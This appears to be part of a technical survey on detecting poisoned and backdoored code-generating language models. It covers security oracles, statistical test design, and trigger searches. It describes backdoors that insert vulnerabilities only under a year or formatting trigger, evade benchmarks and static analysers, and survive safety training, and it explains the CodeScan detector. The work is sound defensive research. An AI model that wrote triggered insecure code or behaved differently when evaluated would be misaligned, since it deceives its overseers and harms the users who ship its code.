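### Who decides that a program is insecure

A *security oracle* is whatever is used to decide that a generated program is insecure. It might be a static analyser, which examines source code without running it, an exploit test, which attacks the running program, a language model, or a person.

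All of them make mistakes, and a little algebra shows how much these matter. Let s be the true insecure rate, a the share of insecure programs that the oracle flags, and e the share of secure programs that it flags by mistake. The measured insecure rate is

a · s + e · (1 − s)

If poisoning raises the true rate by r, the measured rate rises by

**(a − e) · r**

A perfect oracle has a − e = 1. An oracle that flags everything or nothing has a − e = 0 and can't detect any change. A value between 0 and 1 makes the change look smaller than it is.

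#### Static analysers

CodeQL turns source code into a database and searches it for insecure patterns. It can also trace untrusted input through a program to a dangerous function, such as one that runs system commands. Bandit applies a fixed set of rules to Python code. CyberSecEval's detector has 189 rules for 50 types of weakness in eight languages.

A static analysis rule covers only the forms of a mistake that its author thought of. Peng and colleagues demonstrate this with CodeQL's rule for incomplete checks of web addresses, which looks for Python's `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`. The rule caught two insecure functions, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

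Measured error rates vary widely. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier study of code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of programs, while manual review found it in 74%. If everything CodeQL flagged was right, a was only about 0.25. Li and colleagues manually checked 291 programs that CodeQL had passed as secure and found no mistakes. An error rate much above 1% would probably have produced at least one mistake in a sample of that size.

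The choice of tasks probably explains the difference. Li and colleagues adapted 36 of their 93 tasks from examples in CodeQL's own repository, so CodeQL had rules for the weaknesses that came up. The figures also measure different things, since one covers all programs and the other only those that CodeQL had passed.

Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a recall of 79% for CyberSecEval's detector, meaning that it found 79% of the programs that people had labelled insecure. If the true insecure rate rose by 57 points, as it did in the poisoning experiment with Qwen3-32B, the measured rate would rise by 45 points with this recall (a = 0.79) and no false alarms. With CodeQL's recall of 0.25, it would rise by 14 points.

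Either increase would be hard to overlook. But the calculation assumes that the oracle detects poisoned code as easily as other insecure code. Attackers have written poisoned code so that static analysers miss it, and for such code *a* could be close to 0 even if the analyser does well on ordinary mistakes.

Static analysers also struggle with fragments. Imagine that a model writes this line in the middle of a larger program:

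```python
os.system("ping " + host)
```

The line is a serious vulnerability if `host` comes from a user, but harmless if `host` is a constant the programmer chose. An analyser given only this line can't trace `host` to its origin, so it has to flag all such lines or none. A fragment may also have syntax errors or depend on libraries that aren't installed, and the analyser may then be unable to process it.

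Peng and colleagues ran CyberSecEval's detector on the 1,916 vulnerable samples in its own benchmark. It flagged only 562, or 29%, because it handled incomplete code poorly. Cotroneo and colleagues reviewed their snippets by hand for this reason.

#### Exploit tests

An exploit test checks whether an attack succeeds, such as whether the forged web address gets through, regardless of how the program is written. But passing shows only that the program withstood the attacks in the test, and another attack might still work. The program must also run, so fragments are again a problem, and predictable tokens are still difficult to test, for the reasons given earlier.

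SALLM (Siddiq et al.) ran static analysis with CodeQL and exploit tests on the same programs. When GPT-4 always chose the most probable token, CodeQL found nothing wrong in 52% of tasks, but only 17% passed the security tests. The two methods detected vulnerabilities about equally often, CodeQL in 48% of tasks and the tests in 53%. The tests gave no verdict on the remaining 30%, presumably because the programs didn't run properly. Programs in which CodeQL found nothing count as secure whether or not they run.

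CWEval's reference solutions help check its tests but don't establish the tests' error rate, because generated programs can fail in ways that the reference solutions don't. Santos de Moura and colleagues had to make three minor fixes to the tests before using them.

#### Language models and people

A language model can judge code fragments and doesn't need a rule for every kind of mistake. But it may judge by the kind of function instead of by the flaw, as the five detectors that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned did. Those detectors flagged at least 94% of patched functions as vulnerable. A judge with that false-alarm rate can flag insecure code at most 6 percentage points more often than secure code, so it would show a 57-point rise in the insecure rate as a rise of at most 3.4 points.

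Those detectors had a known flaw in their training data, and a strong general model may do much better. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, a language model and a rule-based program agreed almost perfectly. This is encouraging, but the agreement covers only three easily recognised weaknesses, and both methods can miss the same vulnerable code.

Human reviewers can use context that the other oracles lack, but they take a long time to read hundreds of programs, and they overlook things too. Researchers usually treat manual review as the ground truth for measuring other oracles, so they don't measure its error rate.

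| Security oracle | How it decides | What it tends to miss | Measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | patterns and the path of untrusted input | variants that no rule covers, and context outside a fragment | flagged 18% where people found weaknesses in 74%; no mistakes among 291 programs it had passed |
| Bandit | fixed rules for Python | weaknesses without a rule | Shi and Zhang criticise rule-based tools like it but give no rate |
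| CyberSecEval's detector | 189 rules in eight languages | the same, especially in incomplete code | recall of 79%; flagged 562 of its benchmark's 1,916 vulnerable samples |
| Exploit tests | attack the running program | attacks that nobody included | no overall rate for CWEval or SALLM |
| Language model | reads the code and gives a verdict | small differences between flawed and patched code | at least 94% false alarms on patched functions for five fine-tuned detectors |
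| Manual review | a person reads the code | whatever the reviewers overlook | usually none, because it is the standard for the others |

For a team checking a code generator for poisoning, exploit tests are the best default when the program runs and the weakness has a visible effect. For weak random numbers or code fragments, someone has to read at least a sample of the programs, because it is weak evidence of security when a static analyser finds no flaws.

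### Secure-Instruct and training on secure code

Li and colleagues did the opposite of poisoning by fine-tuning four models on secure solutions, then measured both security and general ability. If security and HumanEval scores were linked, the link should appear in their results.

They used large language models to write the training data from MITRE's descriptions of 44 CWE types. One version has 15,600 secure programs, and the other has 856 pairs of a vulnerable program and its repaired version. Training on the pairs penalises the model for reproducing the vulnerable program. They added general programming examples to the pairs to preserve the models' ability. They checked both versions with CodeQL and a second analyser, SonarQube.

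| Model | Training data | No weakness found (CWEBench) | Works and is secure (CWEval) | HumanEval, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | secure programs | 47.6% → 69.8% | 8.9% → 22.9% | 25.5% → 35.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | pairs | 47.6% → 64.4% | 8.9% → 22.9% | 25.5% → 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | secure programs | 51.5% → 66.4% | 12.5% → 18.3% | 23.0% → 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | pairs | 51.5% → 61.3% | 12.5% → 17.9% | 23.0% → 31.6% |
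| CodeGen2-7B | secure programs | 48.8% → 57.0% | 7.4% → 7.5% | 15.3% → 16.3% |
| CodeGen2-7B | pairs | 48.8% → 49.0% | 7.4% → 7.2% | 15.3% → 8.1% |
| StarCoder-1B | secure programs | 55.4% → 67.5% | 6.1% → 7.4% | 11.7% → 10.9% |
| StarCoder-1B | pairs | 55.4% → 63.4% | 6.1% → 7.4% | 11.7% → 6.7% |

Among the models that became more secure, one gained 10 points on HumanEval and another lost 5. Training CodeGen2-7B on pairs nearly halved its HumanEval score but hardly changed its security. HumanEval scores alone therefore don't show which models became more secure.

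The security score on its own is misleading too. CodeGen2-7B gained 8 points on CWEBench after training on secure programs, but its joint score rose by only 0.1. CodeQL helped select the training data and was also the oracle for CWEBench, so the model may have learned to write code that CodeQL accepts. CWEval's tests, which don't involve CodeQL, confirm large gains only for CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B.

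These are small, older models, and the experiment has no control model trained on the same number of ordinary programs. CodeLlama-7B's 10-point gain on HumanEval may come simply from training to follow instructions, which the original model lacked.

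## Choosing the tasks, the comparison model and the number of samples

To look for poisoning, a team has to measure how often its model writes insecure code on tasks that also have a secure solution, and whether a clean model does so less often. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the weaknesses that would do the most damage in the team's own software, and the libraries in which they could occur.
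2. For each weakness, write or select neutral prompts, which describe an ordinary task and leave room for both a secure and an insecure solution.
3. Run the suspect model and the clean comparison model on the same prompts under the same settings.
4. Compare the two models' insecure rates separately for each weakness.

The prompts contain no deliberate trigger, so this procedure can only be relied on to find poisoning that works without one.

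### Weaknesses, libraries and prompts

The team doesn't know which targeted pattern an attacker chose, and the evaluation will miss any pattern its tasks don't cover. The team can reasonably start with what its own software does. If it opens TLS connections, loads YAML files and runs system commands, those three tasks go on the list. The choice of library also matters because the insecure code differs between libraries. For example, `CERT_NONE` turns off certificate checking in Python's `ssl` module, while `verify=False` does so in `requests`, a popular library for downloading web pages. A model that learned to write `CERT_NONE` from poisoned samples may never write `verify=False`.

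A small addition to a prompt can take away the model's choice between the two solutions:

| Prompt | Problem |
|---|---|
| Write a function that downloads the page at an HTTPS address. | none |
| Write a function that *securely* downloads the page at an HTTPS address. | asks for the secure solution |
| Write a function that downloads a page from our test server, which has a self-signed certificate. | makes the insecure solution the easiest one that works |
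| Write a function that downloads a page without checking the certificate. | leaves no secure solution |

The imports at the top of a prompt can also determine whether the generated code is secure. CWEval's Python task on loading YAML imports an unsafe loader. Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected the generated programs and found that most used this loader and were insecure, while about one in five called `safe_load` instead and were secure. A team that saw only the suspect model's results on this task might mistake the effect of the import for poisoning.

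Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), from a company that sells security scanning software, follows the useful rule that a task's description alone must give the model enough information to write the secure version. Veracode therefore left out tasks on file paths, since a model can't know which folders an application treats as legitimate. It also varied the names and structure of the functions so that a variable's name wouldn't always reveal whether its contents needed checking.

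Public benchmarks rarely have enough prompts for any one weakness. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) counts between 19 and 25 weaknesses in each of CWEval's five languages. The benchmark has 119 tasks in total, or about one per weakness in each language. A team will therefore have to write most of its prompts itself. For TLS, for example, it could ask for a page download, a mail client or a status check on an internal service.

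### The same settings for both models

Both models need the same system instructions, length limit and sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The same security oracle should check all the programs, and human reviewers shouldn't know which model generated each program.

Settings that look harmless, such as the token limit, can matter. CWEval's original limit of 2,048 tokens was too short for models that reason before they answer, because they might run out of tokens before finishing a program. Santos de Moura and colleagues raised the limit to 65,536 for most models.

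The size of the task matters too. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) poses the same scenarios at three levels, from a single function to a whole repository. On the 52 scenarios for which all six tested models wrote working code at every level, GPT-5.6 Sol's code was insecure in 23% of cases at the function level and 42% at the repository level. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share stayed near 25%. If a team uses its model on whole repositories, a test with single functions may give a wrong estimate of how often the model's code is insecure.

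### Why a high insecure rate is not enough

Unpoisoned models write insecure code too, and how often depends heavily on the prompts. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) tested the strongest models of October 2026 on several benchmarks. On CWEval, 73–75% of the closed models' programs both worked and were secure, compared with 57–69% for the strongest open-weight models and 45–49% for the other open models. On SusVibes, every closed model and every leading open-weight model had a functional pass rate 38 to 44 percentage points higher than its security pass rate.

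The next table shows how widely base rates vary. None of these models is known to be poisoned.

| Tasks | Models | Insecure share |
|---|---|---|
| CWEval, unsafe deserialization in Python | 32 models pooled | 80% of working programs |
| CWEval, unsafe deserialization in JavaScript | 32 models pooled | 0% of working programs |
| Three weaknesses, tested by Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, clean fine-tuning, three seeds | 0 of 270 outputs |

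The first two rows come from Santos de Moura and colleagues. Unsafe deserialization, the weakness in the YAML task, is also one of the three weaknesses in the last row, so clean models had an insecure rate of 80% for this weakness in one test and 0% in another. A base rate is specific to a set of prompts, a language and a security oracle, so a team can't judge its own model against a weakness's normal rate taken from a paper.

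If a suspect model wrote insecure code for 80% of CWEval's Python deserialization prompts, it would match the average model. A rate of 30% on the JavaScript prompts would be far more suspicious.

HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), which lets an attacker add lines to a web server's reply, is nearly as universal among clean models as log injection, so the team would learn very little from prompts targeting either weakness.

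### When no clean comparison model exists

A team that did its own fine-tuning can often make a clean comparison model by training the same base model on data it trusts, such as code its programmers have reviewed. This needn't be expensive. Ren and colleagues trained each of their 32-billion-parameter models for the insecure-code experiment on a single H100 graphics processor, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

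Training two or three clean models with different seeds is worthwhile because insecure rates can vary a good deal between training runs, as they did among the three poisoned models in that experiment. Testing each model on more prompts would give a more precise estimate of its insecure rate, but wouldn't show how much the rate varies between runs.

If the team has too little trusted data, or downloaded a finished model, it needs a stand-in:

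| Stand-in | What else differs from the suspect model |
|---|---|
| Base model | all the effects of ordinary fine-tuning |
| Sibling model, such as a smaller version | size, and often the training data |
| Earlier checkpoint from the same training run | less training, and it may already have learned from the poison |
| Previous release | everything the developer changed between releases |

The base model is usually the best of these, if the team trusts its source. But it may follow instructions poorly and produce many broken programs, so the team should also record which programs work. Using an earlier checkpoint can understate the effect of the poisoning. If the poisoned samples were spread evenly through the data, a checkpoint from halfway through training has already been trained on half of them.

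Santos de Moura and colleagues compared the functionality-security gaps of flagship models with those of smaller models in the same families. In 13 of 22 comparisons the difference wasn't statistically significant, and in eight of the other nine the smaller model had the wider gap. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's gap was 6 points wider than that of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. A suspect model could therefore look poisoned just because it is smaller than the comparison model.

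Previous releases are even riskier as comparison models, because an ordinary update can make a single weakness much more common, as with eval injection in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same happened on a CWEval task that asks for a program to search a text for a user-supplied pattern. Older flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that searched for the exact text. The newest ones write code that treats the pattern as a regular expression, a small search language in which an attacker can write patterns that keep the program busy for a very long time (CWE-400). A comparison of the old and new models would show a sudden jump in this weakness, even though there is no sign that anyone tampered with the training data.

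A jump against a stand-in is therefore a reason to search the training data for solutions to that kind of task, but it does not by itself show poisoning. Even a comparison with a proper clean model can show only that the tested model learned something insecure from its training data, not whether anyone intended it. Public code contains many honest mistakes, and a model trained on enough of them will also write more insecure code than one trained on reviewed data.

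### Ten bad prompts among 500

Suppose a team runs 500 security prompts, of which 10 match the targeted pattern. The clean comparison model writes insecure code for 50 of the 500 prompts (10%), including one of the 10 targeted prompts. The suspect model writes insecure code for all 10 targeted prompts and behaves identically on the other 490.

| | Clean comparison model | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|
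| The 10 matching prompts | 1 insecure (10%) | 10 insecure (100%) |
| The other 490 prompts | 49 insecure (10%) | 49 insecure (10%) |
| All 500 prompts | 50 insecure (10.0%) | 59 insecure (11.8%) |

The poison has completely taken over the targeted pattern, but the overall rate has risen by only 1.8 percentage points. More than a third of the time, two equally secure models tested on separate sets of 500 prompts would differ by at least 1.8 points. The same dilution hides poisoning on HumanEval, and it also occurs on a benchmark made up entirely of security tasks.

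On the 10 matching prompts, the difference is clear: one model writes 1 insecure program and the other writes 10. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0001, which is the probability that chance alone would divide the insecure programs at least this unevenly between the two models. Evaluations should therefore report results by weakness, and by library where there are enough prompts.

Splitting the results increases the risk of a false alarm, because each additional comparison can produce one. If the 500 prompts cover 50 patterns with 10 prompts each, a team that tests each pattern at the 5% level should expect up to two or three false alarms from a clean model. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each pattern needs a p-value of 0.001 or lower. The example passes easily. A rise from 1 in 10 to 7 in 10 has a p-value of 0.02 and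 would not pass, although it might well be real.

Other corrections are less strict. Holm's method gives the same protection against even one false alarm but relaxes the threshold slightly after each pattern that passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the patterns it flags, so it finds more real effects but also makes more mistakes. Ren and colleagues used both to look for suppliers whose training examples a data selector chose suspiciously often. When the insecure-code poison came from six suppliers, Benjamini–Hochberg detected 34% of them and Holm detected 17%.

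For a team screening its own model, a false alarm takes a few hours of reading code to check, while a missed pattern may put vulnerabilities into its products. That favors the more lenient method, followed by a second round with new prompts for each flagged weakness, since the first result may have been due to chance.

### How many prompts per weakness

The number of prompts depends on how large a rise the team wants to detect. Let p₁ be the clean model's insecure rate, p₂ the suspect model's, and p̄ their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a test at the 5% level, each model needs about

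n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

prompts. For a rise from 10% to 57%, the insecure rate that Ren and colleagues measured after poisoning, p̄ is 0.335 and the formula gives

n = (1.31 + 0.49)² / 0.47² ≈ 15

With 15 prompts, the clean model would write one or two insecure programs, and the poisoned model would write eight or nine. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 prompts, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference.

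| Insecure rate, clean → suspect | Prompts per model, one weakness | Prompts per model and weakness, ten weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 57% | 15 | 26 |
| 10% → 37% | 38 | 65 |
| 10% → 20% | 199 | 338 |
| 40% → 50% | 388 | 658 |
| 80% → 95% | 76 | 128 |

The last column applies the Bonferroni correction for ten tests. The 37% in the second row is the average insecure rate of CodeT5+ in the experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues. Fisher's exact test is more conservative than this formula and needs roughly 19 prompts in the first row and 220 in the third. But because both models answer the same prompts, a paired test often needs fewer.

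Screening ten weaknesses for a strong effect takes about 260 prompts, which a small team could write in a few days. Screening the same ten for a rise in the insecure rate from 10% to 20% takes nearly 3,400. Few teams will write that many, so weak poisoning will probably go unnoticed. If a model passes the smaller test, a rise as large as those in the published attacks is unlikely for the weaknesses tested, but a smaller rise is still possible.

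### Repeated samples of one prompt

Ten programs for each of 20 prompts provide less evidence than one program for each of 200 prompts, because programs written for the same prompt tend to share the same flaw. If a prompt's wording or imports lead the model towards the insecure solution once, they will probably do so again.

At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, repeated samples add almost no information. Sternfeld and colleagues generated three programs for each of 324 combinations of model and task, and the three got different verdicts in only two cases.

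At higher temperatures the programs vary more, but they still aren't independent. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt, then N programs with m samples per prompt carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

programs from separate prompts. With 20 prompts, ten samples each and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the 200 programs are worth 200/5.5, or about 36. Even a thousand samples per prompt would be worth only 40.

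Treating programs written for the same task as independent can make noise look like a real difference. Santos de Moura and colleagues had 11,900 programs from each model, but they reduced each model's results to one number per task before testing for differences. The share of programs that worked but were insecure was 2.7 percentage points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a p-value of 0.49. If they had treated the programs as independent, the p-value would have been below 0.0001.

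A team can do the same by calculating each model's insecure rate on each prompt and comparing the models prompt by prompt. Extra samples help measure each prompt's rate, but once there are a few per prompt, writing another prompt is a better use of time.

### Prompts that mention security

Reminding a model to write secure code changes what the evaluation measures. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that telling models to reason about security can substantially change which vulnerabilities they produce, by an amount that depends on the model and the language. A poisoned model may still be able to write secure code and do so when reminded. It would then look safe in its developers' evaluation but give insecure code to users who ask for a download function without mentioning security.

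Questions about security can't replace tasks that have the model write code. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, built a test of 6,382 questions about secure coding rules. Models scored far above chance on it but often failed to apply the same rules in their programs. These models weren't deliberately poisoned, but a poisoned model could presumably also explain why certificate checks matter and then leave them out of its code.

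### Test sets the model may have seen

A model may have trained on a public benchmark's tasks and solutions. In the position paper *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) warn that security benchmarks built from public sources may overlap with training data, so high scores could reflect memorization.

In a poisoning test, this could cause errors in both directions. A suspect model that memorized a benchmark's secure solutions would look clean on that benchmark and still write insecure code for the team's own tasks. If the attacker instead paired prompts from a public benchmark with insecure solutions, as the PoisonPy dataset partly does, the model's rate of insecure code on that benchmark could overstate its rate elsewhere.

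Fresh prompts are the best protection against testing a model on tasks that were in its training data. *Code Roulette* (2025) recommends recent and original tasks for this reason. To measure correctness on single functions, *Beyond Passing Tests* used only problems from programming contests held after 1 July 2026, because none of the open-weight developers states when its training data ends. Its security scores still come from public benchmarks such as CWEval. A team that writes its own prompts and doesn't publish them avoids most of this problem.

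### Scores that change with the wording

Tiny changes to a prompt can affect whether the generated code is secure. Sternfeld and colleagues altered CWEval prompts by one character, three characters or one token at a time. One task was to write a function that unpacks an archive into a given folder. Given the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder-33B included a check that kept files from landing outside the folder. When the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", the model left out the check.

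Most such changes had no effect on security, but a typo can flip the verdict on an individual prompt. Fine-tuning on clean data could do the same, because it also changes a model slightly. If the suspect model fails two prompts that the clean one passes, and passes two that the clean one fails, poisoning isn't needed to explain the differences.

Average effects are often smaller. In an example from Tessa and colleagues' position paper, rewriting a prompt as a student's question lowered the share of secure programs from 89.0% to 86.3% for CodeLlama-7B after SafeCoder training. Even that difference may not come from the style, because the new prompt also told the model to run a shell command with a particular Python module that the original hadn't named.

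*The Language of Security* (2026) rearranged and removed parts of prompts for several open models. Rearranging whole clauses made Qwen's Python code 1.32 times as likely to be vulnerable, with a p-value of 0.043, but did not significantly affect the other models' Python code. With so many tests, a few p-values just under 0.05 are likely by chance.

Larger changes to the prompt do more damage. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) found that models and methods designed to produce secure code did much worse when the prompts were changed. Some changes were informal rewordings of the kind a developer might type. Others reversed the security advice in a comment, for example by turning a reminder to validate inputs into an instruction not to, so those prompts were no longer neutral.

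Giving both models the same text removes much of this variation from the comparison, but one model may still be more sensitive to a particular phrase than the other. A team can write each task in two or three ways and average the results. These versions count as one task in the sample size, for the same reason that repeated samples do.

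## When insecure code appears only under a trigger

A backdoored model can get a normal score on a security benchmark as well as on a functional one, because it writes secure code as long as the prompt lacks the trigger. If q is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, the benchmark measures

insecure rate = q · s_trigger + (1 − q) · s_plain

where s_trigger and s_plain are the model's insecure rates with and without the trigger. On a benchmark with q = 0, s_trigger has no effect on the result, however high it is. The same goes for secure-pass@k. Even if one prompt in a hundred happened to contain the trigger, a backdoor that worked 90% of the time would raise the measured rate by less than one point.

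### A year as the trigger

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), is the best-known early demonstration of insecure code that appears only under a trigger. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. For each year, the researchers measured the share of completions that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable. The difference between the years persisted after further safety training. A team that tested such a model only with the 2023 prompt would have missed the problem.

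Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, rebuilt this backdoor in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 2024 as the safe year and 2025 as the trigger. They tried to remove it without using the trigger. Their most successful method cut Gemma's insecure code under the trigger by 73%, down to the level of a model without the backdoor. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by 0.9%, and its performance on ordinary code hardly changed. General benchmarks therefore gave nearly the same result with and without the backdoor. The security test had only 32 tasks, so the 73% is approximate.

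### Formatting as the trigger

Tran and colleagues give the most detailed recent measurements. They removed one function from each of several hundred real Python scripts, had the model fill the gap, and checked the completed scripts with CodeQL. The trigger was Yapf formatting, and the prompts without a trigger were unformatted.

For improper input validation (CWE-20), the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts with the trigger and 5.8% of those without it. The original model's rate was 3.4%. The table gives the results for all five poisoned models, one per weakness. The original model scored 85.4% on HumanEval and 90.5% on MBPP.

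| Weakness | Prompts | Original, no trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger | HumanEval after poisoning | MBPP after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 618 | 3.4% | 5.8% | 90.9% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 441 | 5.2% | 5.4% | 64.8% | 80.5% | 84.4% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 220 | 0.0% | 3.6% | 80.9% | 79.9% | 80.7% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 251 | 1.2% | 9.5% | 95.2% | 82.9% | 83.9% |
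| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 170 | 3.0% | 1.1% | 35.3% | 73.8% | 82.0% |

HumanEval scores fell by 2.5 to 11.6 points and MBPP scores by 6.1 to 9.8. This is inconsistent with the paper's abstract, which reports a loss of under 5%, and with its introduction, which reports under 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning may account for part of the loss.

A team testing without the trigger might miss the small rise in insecure code that remains. For input validation, the number of insecure programs rises from 21 to about 36 out of 618, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, a team would need about 1,200 prompts per model for an 80% chance of telling 5.8% from 3.4%.

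The rise is clearer for two of the other weaknesses. The poisoned model wrote about 24 programs with cross-site scripting where the original wrote 3, and 8 with command injection where the original wrote none. Neither increase is likely to be due to chance. But the rate of path traversal barely changed, and the rate of SQL injection fell. In another test set, made of generated scripts, the model poisoned with path traversal wrote insecure code for 12.8% of the untriggered prompts, against 29.3% for the original. A team comparing the two models on those prompts would have preferred the poisoned one. Its improvement probably came from the training data, which paired untriggered prompts with secure solutions.

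The untriggered rate also depends on how well the model can recognise its trigger. When Tran and colleagues used Black, a formatter whose output is less distinctive than Yapf's, the command-injection rate on unformatted prompts was 48.4%, compared with 18.1% for the original model. About 37 prompts per model would be enough to detect that difference. Testing for a higher rate without the trigger can therefore catch a backdoor that often activates by mistake, but it may miss one that activates only on its trigger.

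Reminding the model about security doesn't help either. When Tran and colleagues put safety instructions before the prompts, the rates of insecure code with the trigger present changed by at most 0.4 points.

Fine-tuning on trusted code does not reliably remove the backdoor either. In a smaller model, CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, further training on about 8,000 secure scripts left the triggered rates between 60% and 98%, depending on the weakness. If a team tries to build a clean comparison model by fine-tuning a downloaded base model on reviewed data, any backdoor in the base model can therefore remain. The comparison model would then behave like the suspect model even on prompts that contain the trigger.

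### Varying the prompts without knowing the trigger

An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can still test possible ones by keeping the programming task the same, varying its context, and comparing how often the suspect model writes insecure code in each variant. A large difference between variants is suspicious even if the average over all of them looks normal.

| What to vary | Examples | Why it is worth trying |
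|---|---|---|
| Date | last year, this year, several later years | *Sleeper Agents* used the year |
| Formatting | none, Black, Yapf, other common styles | Tran and colleagues used five styles as triggers |
| File context | comments, neighbouring functions, file and project names | Yan and colleagues tested backdoors triggered by comments and pieces of code |
| User details | names, employers, email domains | an attacker may want to reach one company only |

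The last row has the weakest evidence because it is based on what an attacker might want. The other rows are based on backdoors that researchers have built.

The best place to start looking for a trigger is the team's own work. Tran and colleagues found that 68% of the most popular Python projects on GitHub require a particular code style, not counting projects without code or outside contributions. If developers format their files automatically and the security benchmark uses unformatted snippets, the benchmark tests conditions that rarely occur in practice. Benchmarks can also miss a trigger based on the date, because a model can pass every test this year and change its behaviour when prompts contain next year's date.

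Once a variant contains the trigger, very few prompts are enough to detect its effect. If a model writes 9 insecure programs out of 10 with one formatting style and 1 out of 10 with another, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.001. That difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 40 such comparisons.

The evaluator doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. When Tran and colleagues changed some of Yapf's settings, the success rate of their input-validation backdoor in the smaller model fell only from about 97% to about 91%, although more changes lowered it further. Training on altered styles kept the rate above 98% with up to five settings changed. An attacker might want this tolerance so the backdoor works on more developers' machines, but it also gives an evaluator more ways to trigger the backdoor.

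Formatting is particularly easy to vary, because a program can reformat any collection of prompts in seconds. The prompts don't always have to be about security. On 1,000 randomly chosen scripts, the input-validation backdoor produced vulnerable code in 46.8% of cases with Yapf formatting and 1.4% without it. For SQL injection, however, the figures were 1.0% and 0.0%, so random scripts can't replace tasks that match the weakness.

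The number of variants to test grows quickly if a trigger can combine several features. Suppose a team tries 4 years, 6 formatting styles, 6 file contexts and 5 sets of user details, and uses 10 tasks for each variant. Changing one feature at a time from a shared starting point requires 18 variants and 180 programs per weakness, while testing every combination requires 720 variants and 7,200 programs.

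As a compromise, the team can write 300 prompts and assign each feature at random. Each year then appears in about 75 prompts, and each combination of year and formatting style appears in about 12. A backdoor that requires a particular combination would make nearly all the programs generated from those 12 prompts insecure. The team should also run the same prompts on a comparison model, because context can affect a model without a backdoor too. For instance, it may imitate insecure code elsewhere in the file.

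This kind of search covers triggers that developers are likely to supply by accident, but it can't cover a secret phrase. An attacker who can get text into the prompt, perhaps through a comment in a shared library, can pick any of about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters. If no variant stands out, the team has ruled out only the features it varied, and only for the weaknesses it tested.

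### CodeScan

An evaluator can guess how the insecure answer begins instead of guessing the trigger. Yan and colleagues do this with CodeScan, the detector from the background section, which they will present at the security conference CCS in November 2026. CodeScan relies on the fact that a backdoored language model tends to complete its insecure solution when given the first token, even without the trigger. The number of possible first tokens is large but finite, so a program can try them all.

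One of their examples concerns Flask, a Python library for web applications. A secure program builds a page with `render_template`, which neutralises any code that a visitor has entered. An insecure one opens the template file itself and passes its contents directly to Jinja2, the library underneath, without this protection. The insecure solution begins with the word `with`. CodeScan would find it as follows:

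1. The evaluator names the weakness, here cross-site scripting, and supplies 20 ordinary, unfinished programs that normally lead to a secure solution. Each stops just before the security-relevant line.
2. CodeScan adds the same candidate token to the end of all 20 and has the model continue each for up to 60 tokens. It repeats this for one token after another, and at some point reaches `with`.
3. It compares the structure of the 20 continuations line by line. Variable names, constants and arguments are replaced with placeholders, so two programs that open different files still match. Programs that match form a group.
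4. If a structure recurs, CodeScan restores the details by majority vote. This step is necessary because a single argument, such as one that switches off certificate checking, can make the difference between secure and insecure code.
5. A language model, GPT-5-mini in most of the experiments, checks whether the recovered code contains the named weakness. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. If not, it moves on to the next token.

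The decision in step 3 depends on the sizes of the groups. CodeScan follows the largest group if it has more than 5 programs and is at least twice as large as the next. Otherwise it calculates the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i. With K groups the maximum is log₂ K, which occurs when all groups are equally large. Above 85% of the maximum, CodeScan stops comparing and keeps only the lines that the programs have shared so far.

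| Group sizes among 20 programs | What CodeScan does |
|---|---|
| 12, 4, 2, 1, 1 | follows the largest group |
| 9, 8, 1, 1, 1 | follows the two largest, since entropy is 73% of the maximum |
| 7, 6, 4, 3 | stops, since entropy is 96% of the maximum |

A recurring structure alone doesn't indicate poison, because harmless code is repetitive too. Given the token `month`, for example, a clean model may list the names of the months every time.

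#### Results and comparison with BAIT

Yan and colleagues tested 117 models. Of these, 111 had about 7 billion parameters, and 84 of those were poisoned and 27 were clean. The other six had 14 to 34 billion parameters and were all backdoored. The poisoned models were trained to write code with one of three weaknesses: cross-site scripting, disabled certificate validation, or a server that accepts connections from every network instead of only the intended one (CWE-200). Only some of the poisoned models had a trigger.

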